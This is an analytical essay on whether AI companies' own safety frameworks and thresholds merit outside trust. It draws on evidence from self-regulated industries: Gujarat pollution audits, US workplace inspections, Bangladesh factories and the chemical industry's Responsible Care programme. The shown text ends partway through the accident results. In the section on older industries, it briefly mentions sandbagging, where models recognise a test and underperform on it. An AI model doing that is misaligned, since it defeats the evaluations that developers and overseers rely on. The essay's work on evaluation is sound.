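# When AI Developers' Own Safety Metrics Deserve Trust: The Evidence from Industry Self-Regulation

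## What developer-defined safety metrics are and what trusting them would mean

A developer-defined safety metric is a threshold, test or judgement of risk that an AI company defines and applies to its own models. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use these metrics to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep training, without extra protection. Each company sets out its metrics in a public policy, known as a safety framework, that links dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

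The practice dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea and Anthropic published its first policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. They have mostly left the content to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and at least one must be above the model's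 present level.

AI companies' safety frameworks began as self-regulation, meaning rules that a firm or an industry body sets for itself beyond what the law requires. Chemical makers, banks, carmakers and stockbrokers have worked under such rules, some for decades, and researchers have measured the results. Their findings bear on how much safer outsiders should believe an AI model to be when its developer announces that it has passed the company's own safety tests.

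### From a risk to a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the AI developers in the Forum usually grade a model in two stages. A company's staff first test whether the model has reached a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the company must do more. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore pass because the company concludes either that it is too weak to be dangerous or that it is dangerous but the safeguards are good enough.

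The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a threshold for a risk that Anthropic itself chose. The risk is that people with modest training use a model to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon and cause a catastrophe. The policy also has thresholds for novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the automation of research.

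A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but no figure for significant help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the equivalent threshold at "meaningful" assistance to a novice compared with what that novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold has no baseline year. The same model could meet one company's threshold and not the other's, even if both companies applied their policies faithfully.

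Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so staff choose them as they go. METR lists the tests they used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Staff ran uplift trials, which test how much a novice gains from access to the model, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Someone still has to decide which results amount to significant help.

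At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risk and draft a risk report, which argues, with evidence, how much risk the company's models pose. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body within Anthropic's governance, are told afterwards. They must approve the report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models make the world dangerous anyway.

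For a model over this threshold, Anthropic promises to use classifiers to screen for dangerous requests and answers, vet users who get exemptions from that screening, pay people who find ways around it, and maintain security controls against theft of the model. The standard for these protections is again an argument rather than a number. A developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but declines to guarantee it, because attackers adapt. The same two officers who ruled on the assessment then decide whether to release the model.

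At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the account of how each kind of harm could come about. It also reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises on release, as described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If it reaches the Critical threshold, the company must have them while the model is still in development, and must halt development until it has specified what adequate means. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cyberattack capability, and released the model the same day with stronger protections.

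OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The *Financial Times* had reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Four jobs that can sit inside or outside the firm

Grading involves four jobs: setting the standard, measuring, checking the measurement, and punishing failure. Under a purely voluntary framework, an AI company does nearly all of these itself. A driver on a road does none of them, because legislators set the speed limit, a police officer measures the speed, and a court hears the driver's objections and imposes the fine.

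At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the standard, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Staff do most of the measuring, but outsiders do some of the checking. Anthropic commits to a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. The company's own officers or oversight bodies decide whether both conditions are met. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, Anthropic commissions another outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but this check does not cover whether the results were right.

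Punishment is the weakest of the four. Employees can report breaches anonymously, the company must investigate, and the board gets quarterly updates. Anthropic then takes whatever corrective action it considers proportionate, but no fine, expulsion or blocked release follows automatically.

Different parties can set a safety standard, measure against it, check the measurements and punish violations, and much of the confusion about "independent oversight" comes from treating these jobs as one. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer that violates its own safety framework also breaks the law, so the state takes on some of the punishing while the company still sets the standard. The Frontier Model Forum describes several roles for outside evaluators. In confirmation, they re-run or review the developer's own tests, while in robustness work they apply methods of their own choosing. In supplementation,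 they help a developer that lacks expertise or staff with its assessment. All of these put an outside name in the published report, but people hired to supplement the company's work are measuring for the company, and nobody has yet checked their measurements. According to the Forum, the developer decides in each case when to bring in outsiders and how thorough their work is.

### The case for self-grading and the case against it

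The first argument for having developers test their own models is that the people who trained a model know best how to draw out its capabilities, and a dangerous-capability test is only as good as that effort. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few outside organisations can do this work securely and rigorously. Without technical standards, two competent assessors may also design tests whose results can't be compared. To repeat a company's test properly, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which are trade secrets or would be hazardous to share. The Forum concludes that outside assessment can complement internal processes but not replace them.

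Speed is another argument for letting developers define their own metrics. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed evaluations that could keep pace, with deeper exercises from time to time to validate them. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, and waiting for them could add a month to a release. Nobody yet knows how to write a good permanent standard for capabilities that change every few months, which is one reason to let the people closest to the work revise it.

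Much of this is right, but it does not fully support the proponents' case. Expertise and access are reasons for company staff to do the measuring, but they are weak reasons for the company to choose the pass mark and no reason for it to decide what happens after a failure. Outside assessors are scarce partly because no developer has to use them, so organisations will not build up the skill. The Forum acknowledges in its own report that outsiders who replicate a company's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in the original set-up or bias in the scoring. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

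The case against trusting these metrics is that the developer benefits when its model passes. If the model fails, the developer has to build safeguards, turn away some customers, delay a release or stop development while competitors continue. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This incentive can affect results even when everyone is honest, because staff can favor a pass when they choose among tests, decide how many attempts a model gets and interpret borderline results.

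Tests for dangerous capabilities are also easy to bias towards a pass, because a skill that the testers failed to draw out looks the same as a skill the model lacks. Anthropic's public log of its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) includes an example from 2024. Reviewing its first year under the policy, the company found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. An outsider can fairly read this as candour, since nobody forced Anthropic to publish the lapses, but also as a case of one organisation writing a rule, missing it, assessing how much the miss mattered and then relaxing the rule.

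Developers' room for discretion has been growing. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

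### What a pass should do to an outsider's belief

Trust can mean a general feeling of goodwill towards a company. A more useful meaning is narrower: how far a pass should move the probability that an outsider assigns to the model being unsafe. Here "unsafe" means that the model's real risk is above the level the outsider would accept, whatever the company concluded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the move:

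$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe}) \cdot P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe}) \cdot P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe}) \cdot P(\text{safe})}$$

To illustrate, suppose that 20% of models are unsafe and that 95% of the safe ones pass. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass. The important number is then how many of the 200 unsafe models also pass. Suppose 20% of them pass under strict grading and 80% pass under lenient grading, where staff use their discretion generously.

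| | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models that pass (of 200) | 40 | 160 |
| Chance that a model is unsafe, given a pass | 5% | about 17% |
| Chance that a model is unsafe, given a fail | 80% | 50% |

Before any test, an outsider estimates a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. Passing a strict test lowers that estimate to 5%, while passing a lenient one barely changes it. If unsafe models passed as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the estimate at 20%, and the outsider could ignore the developer's announcement.

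Leniency weakens a fail as evidence much less than it weakens a pass. Even the lenient grader's fail raises the probability from 20% to 50%, because a grader inclined to pass models fails one only when the evidence is hard to dismiss. So an outsider can take a company's bad news about its own model seriously and discount its good news without being inconsistent.

Outsiders can't detect lenient grading from the published results alone. In the lenient case, 920 of the 1,000 models pass, but the strict grader would also pass 920 if only 4% of the models were unsafe to begin with. A high pass rate may mean that the models are safe or that the grading is lenient, and collecting more pass results won't settle which. To find out, someone has to compare the grades with ground truth, meaning the real outcomes.

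The formula also shows why the four jobs matter separately. The share of unsafe models that pass can rise because the company set the threshold too high, its staff tested half-heartedly, or nobody challenged a generous reading of the results. An outside check on the measurements would not correct a badly set threshold.

### When breaking the rule pays

Bayes' rule takes the grader's behaviour as given. Economists' usual account of deterrence deals with where that behaviour comes from. Let $G$ be what a firm gains by breaking a rule, $p$ the chance that someone catches it, and $F$ the penalty if they do. Breaking the rule pays when

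$$G > p \times F$$

Suppose a company can earn an extra $100 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing sooner. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion for honesty to be more profitable. If outside checks raise that chance to one in two, the penalty only has to exceed $200 million. The expected penalty is the chance of exposure multiplied by the size of the penalty, so if either is zero, there is no deterrent. Lost customers, departing staff and a damaged reputation count as penalties just as fines do, provided they really follow from exposure.

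Vague rules weaken this condition. When the threshold is "significant" help, a company that shades its judgement may not have broken any rule an outsider could identify, so $p$ is tiny however many inspectors there are. A company that can amend its own policy can also change a demanding rule before breaking it. The first version of Anthropic's policy contained a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

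The inequality describes a firm that weighs the odds of being caught cheating. It fits less well when staff sincerely believe a convenient result, because they don't think they are cheating. An outside check can still help them, even without a penalty, by finding the error.

### Improved outcomes, cover and the record of other industries

A safety framework improves outcomes if fewer unsafe models reach the public, or safeguards arrive earlier and hold up better, than if the company had not adopted it. Published policies, completed tests and appointed officers might lead to these outcomes, but they aren't outcomes themselves. A framework serves as cover when a company adopts it for the reputation or legal protection it brings but doesn't follow it. A framework written in good faith can also become cover if the company loosens its rules as soon as they become expensive to follow.

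Comparing firms that join a voluntary programme with firms that stay out is a misleading way to judge the programme's effect, because the two groups differ beforehand, a problem known as self-selection. Careful firms may join because compliance is easy for them, which makes the programme look more effective than it is. Firms with poor records may join because they need a better reputation, which makes it look less effective than it is. Better evidence comes from following the same firms before and after they join, or from randomly assigning firms to different rules.

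Self-regulation sometimes works. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay from around 2006 by the management scholar Andrew King, describes fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia who cut their own catch limits and ended up with healthier stocks and higher profits. Overfishing hurts the people who fish, so they benefited directly from restraint. An AI company that released a dangerous model would suffer too, but most of the harm would fall on others, and a company that delayed a release out of caution would bear the disadvantage alone. Comparing programmes across industries, King identified two main conditions for success: a direct sanction for members who fail to comply and an impartial evaluation of whether they do. His own research on chemical makers found that members of a programme that at first had neither did worse than non-members. Because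 these conditions come from comparing programmes after the fact, they are best treated as hypotheses to test against stronger evidence.

AI developers already look to older industries for methods. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be in place before its most advanced training runs continue, and named aviation and nuclear power as the standard to aim for. It doubted that arguments about AI could soon be as rigorous, because new capabilities emerge unpredictably. That doubt applies to any comparison between AI and other industries. Models may also recognise a test and underperform on it without anyone at the company intending it, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists among its research concerns.

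The evidence from older industries that applies best to AI is about how people behave when they benefit from a passing result. An engineer choosing among defensible test conditions and a bank estimating the risk of its own loans face much the same temptation as a safety team with a launch date. Older industries also have real outcomes to check metrics against, which AI mostly lacks. Researchers can measure a chimney's emissions or count the loans that default, then compare the figure with what the firm reported, but nobody can safely wait to see whether a model helps someone build a weapon. In a few cases, researchers could also randomly assign who chose and paid the inspector.

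## Field experiments on who picks and pays the inspector

Inspectors who need a firm's repeat business have a reason to go easy on it. To measure how much this matters, researchers have to change who hires the inspector, keep everything else the same for the firms, and then check the inspectors' reports themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

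### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court, which thought government inspections were failing, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so it barred audit firms from serving the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could also lose their certification.

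The safeguards did little, because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator only skimmed the reports because it considered them useless. Plant owners went to court to have the requirement scrapped, complaining that the regulator never followed up on it.

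Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly place about half of the eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges tested whether auditors reported truthfully by repeating a random 20% of their readings unannounced. These backchecks measured the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

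The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' results under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of readings were false passes, meaning the auditor reported a level within the legal limit when the true level was above it. For particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors did this by reporting levels just under the limit. They placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

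The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the true readings did not. This rules out two innocent explanations, that plants cleaned up just enough to comply or that regulators set the limit at a level most plants already met, because either would have made the true readings bunch too. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors reported, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

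The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. The table below converts the results for all pollutants into the probabilities that matter to someone reading an audit report, assuming that auditors almost never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Plant picks and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Readings reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
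| Over-limit readings that passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading was over the limit, given a pass | 34% | 8% |

A pass from an auditor hired by the plant was weak evidence of compliance, lowering the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%. Under the new rules, a pass lowered it from 39% to 8%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

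### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Audit firms volunteered for the new scheme, so it might have attracted the honest ones. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). For each of these firms, they compared its reports on plants it had been assigned with its reports on plants that had hired it, so differences between firms in honesty, skill or equipment could not affect the comparison.

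Across all auditors, reports under the new rules were 15 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit, and within the same firm they were 18 points less likely. The change in reporting therefore came from the incentives rather than from a better class of auditor. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the higher fees made auditors more honest by making them richer, since a richer firm could have afforded to report honestly at all its plants.

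This test was less conclusive when the researchers compared each audit with its own backcheck, which allows for any real change in pollution but left them with far fewer readings. The estimate within firms still pointed towards more honest reporting, but it was smaller than the estimate across all auditors and not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment, flat pay and backchecks together, and there were too few plants to test each part on its own. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. Auditors who got higher pay without backchecks could pocket the money or hand some of it back to the plant. A reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business if there were backchecks but no random assignment. If auditors were randomly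 assigned but their fee wasn't regulated, the fee might not cover the cost of measuring.

Some weaker evidence bears on individual parts of the scheme. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread) at the start of the second year, when the scheme began paying auditors for accuracy. But all the auditors in the scheme got that incentive at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. An AI regulator that introduced surprise re-tests but let developers keep choosing their evaluators would be trying a combination that nobody tested in Gujarat.

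### Cleaner plants where penalties were likely

Six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. That reduction is meaningful because, for one common measure of water pollution, one standard deviation was about 200 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30.

The fall in pollution came mainly from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

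The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's records suggest that only they had much reason to clean up. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits made the regulator more likely to learn of any violation, but the penalty was large only for the worst offenders.

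Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with auditors. The study persuaded the regulator to adopt random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research.

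### Safety inspections in the United States

In Gujarat, both groups of plants had outside auditors, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when a firm that nobody was examining gets an inspection. Workplace safety inspections in California are a closer test of that. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not picked (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012).

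Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, as Levine told a congressional committee that year. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

Levine and colleagues counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that companies must keep. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the company to fix them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous even as it gets safer. In the late 1980s, federal regulators imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturers then more than doubled.

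The study is less of an experiment than its title suggests, because the researchers never had the list from which the agency randomly chose firms. Instead, they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence as moderate. The sample covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

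The same researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The analysis they had planned in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces, found a smaller effect. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected within three years, which would reduce any measured difference between the groups. Outside inspection probably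 reduces injuries by a few percent, or perhaps a tenth.

Levine also explained to Congress why figures from a voluntary scheme can't show whether it works. Members of the federal Voluntary Protection Programs have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but firms must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay in. Suppose a hundred average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Only the firms that have a couple of lucky years will qualify, so the members will appear to have improved.

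### Clothing buyers as enforcers in Bangladesh

Private companies can also enforce safety rules. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 garment workers, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but did little to enforce the rule. A group of 29 clothing buyers, including Walmart, Target and Costco, enforced it on their own suppliers. A factory that repeatedly failed to comply could lose all 29 as customers, and the group suspended 179 factories in about five years.

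Boudreau (2024, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*) randomised which of 84 supplier factories faced this enforcement first. The 41 chosen factories had to write a plan for their committee and send in evidence of each required activity within days. The buyers' staff followed up for six months with calls, emails and visits, some of them unannounced. The other 43 stayed under the buyers' ordinary monitoring, so the experiment measured the effect of extra pressure on firms that already had an outside enforcer.

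Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. At the second visit, 56% of committees in the chosen factories had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the others. An index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, and visits to factory clinics fell by roughly 15%, though only 62 factories had usable clinic records. Officially recorded injuries, if anything, rose slightly, and the increase was in minor injuries. Boudreau interprets this as workers becoming more willing to report minor injuries, a reporting problem that Levine and colleagues avoided in California.

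Nearly all the gains in compliance came from factories that were already well managed, where compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations. In badly managed factories it rose by 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs in the short run. Safety also improved more in well-managed factories, but with 84 factories in the experiment, that difference could be due to chance. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the gain in compliance had lasted, while the gain in safety had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. Deaths were too rare for the experiment to measure any effect on them.

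Boudreau's staff also found that 13 of the 36 committees then in the programme had never done a risk assessment, although the buyers' records credited all 13 with one. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The buyers enforcing the programme were outsiders who could impose a severe sanction, but they were still wrong about more than a third of the factories on this point. They had relied heavily on evidence that the factories sent in.

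### A fixed limit, a measurable pollutant and the power to close a plant

Auditors outside Gujarat face the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. AI developers also choose their outside evaluators, but the Gujarat remedy is harder to apply to AI because it depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

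Gujarat had a fixed legal limit on emissions, so an auditor who wanted to pass a chimney that exceeded it had to write down a false number, which a second reading could expose. If the threshold is as loose as "significant" help, a backcheck could repeat the test and confirm the score but would not catch a generous interpretation of it.

The colleges could also measure the same thing as the auditors, using the same equipment and standard procedures. Readings still varied from day to day, and the researchers needed hundreds of them to distinguish dishonesty from random variation. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and each releases a handful a year. AI testing also lacks standard procedures, so paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team would make little sense yet.

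Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and more wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Evaluating an AI model securely is probably more like financial auditing than like sampling a chimney's emissions. An outside body could still choose the evaluator and set the fee, even if it kept the same evaluator for several years.

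Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and in the year before the experiment it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of the plants. The buyers in Bangladesh could end a factory's contracts with 29 customers. Without a comparable threat, better measurement of AI models might improve outsiders' knowledge without changing developers' conduct much, as happened with the Gujarat plants that were only slightly over the limit.

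## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme before and after outside certification

In Gujarat and Bangladesh, someone outside the firm could impose a serious penalty. American chemical makers ran Responsible Care, a safety and pollution programme, for more than a decade without such penalties, then brought in outside auditors in 2005. The programme has spread to about 60 countries. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a national commission recommended after the 2010 BP oil spill that offshore drillers copy it, although nobody had yet shown that it prevented accidents. Economists have since compared members with non-members on both pollution and accidents, which makes Responsible Care one of the few self-regulation schemes with a measured record.

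### Over 100 practices and no required result

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public held it against the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation.

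The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the next year. All of its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, had to sign up. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and the handling of products after sale. Together the codes listed over 100 management practices.

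The codes required firms to adopt certain practices but set no standards for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association with the chief executive's signature. The association could in theory expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other.

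Responsible Care members promised, among other things, to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies. To test this, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 members' plants in 1992 with nine questions, and only about one plant in ten answered them all (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

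### Who joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox used the programme to test two opposing predictions. One was that firms would act opportunistically. Those with poor records would join to hide among better ones, and members would make less effort after joining because outsiders could not tell who was following the codes. Membership would also help protect a firm after an accident, since the firm could cite it as evidence that it had not been negligent.

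The other prediction was that members would improve even without penalties. Executives would not want their peers to see them lagging, the codes would change what managers considered normal, and the association's meetings would spread know-how. Members should have cleaned up faster than non-members if this prediction was right, and more slowly if they were mostly opportunists.

The test covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms and used data on the toxic emissions that plants reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was. They worked out how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would usually emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

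Firms were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were dirty for their branch of the industry, belonged to a dirtier branch, were large, or had names that business students recognised. This fits the opportunism story, but dirty firms may instead have joined because they had the most to learn from the others, and well-known firms because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name.

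How members performed after joining is better evidence. From 1990 to 1996, they improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. King and Lenox also used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm only with itself at other times, but the results were inconclusive. The method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them. The estimated gap between firms grew to 0.070, but its margin of error almost tripled, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers compared plants rather than firms, the gap shrank to almost nothing.

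A second comparison was more robust. After 1990, non-member firms' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. At the plant level, members also sped up their cuts, but by only about half as much as non-members. These differences remained statistically significant with fixed effects.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by turning public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates its effect on the whole industry, whose toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. But other things also changed around 1990, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the programme's. The comparison still counts against the idea that peer pressure and shared know-how made members improve faster than non-members.

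### More pollution but fewer accidents

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought that King and Lenox had not dealt properly with self-selection. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addressed this with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that pushes some firms into a programme but has no other connection to the outcome, so it works a little like the lottery in a field experiment.

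In their hypothetical example, local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it already has to make some of the cuts that membership requires. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana where nothing has changed. Researchers can then compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners were not forced to clean up a plant elsewhere.

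The method fails if the push affects the outcome in some other way. For example, Dow might develop cleaner equipment for New Jersey and then install it in Louisiana too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that such spillover is negligible. Their statistical checks found no sign of a problem, though such checks cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

The 2013 version of the study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining offset roughly four years of that decline. Pollution per employee rose by 15.1%.

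The size of this effect is uncertain. A working version of the study, with 2,735 plants, estimated the effect on pollution per employee at between a 2% fall and a 12% rise, which is not clearly different from zero. But membership did not significantly reduce average pollution in any of that version's many variations. It also found that membership did the most harm at the cleaner plants, while some of the dirtiest may have improved a little.

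The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. They counted workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership cut these accidents by 69%. The table shows the basis for that estimate. Its second column covers only accidents involving process safety, such as leaks, fires and explosions, or breaches of government rules related to the Responsible Care codes.

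| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All serious accidents | Process-safety and code-related accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, modelled with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members, modelled without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. The 69% is the difference between the last two rows of the first column, so it depends on a model's estimate of how many accidents members would have had if they had not joined. That estimate is high because the model implies that the firms most likely to join were also more dangerous in ways the data do not record.

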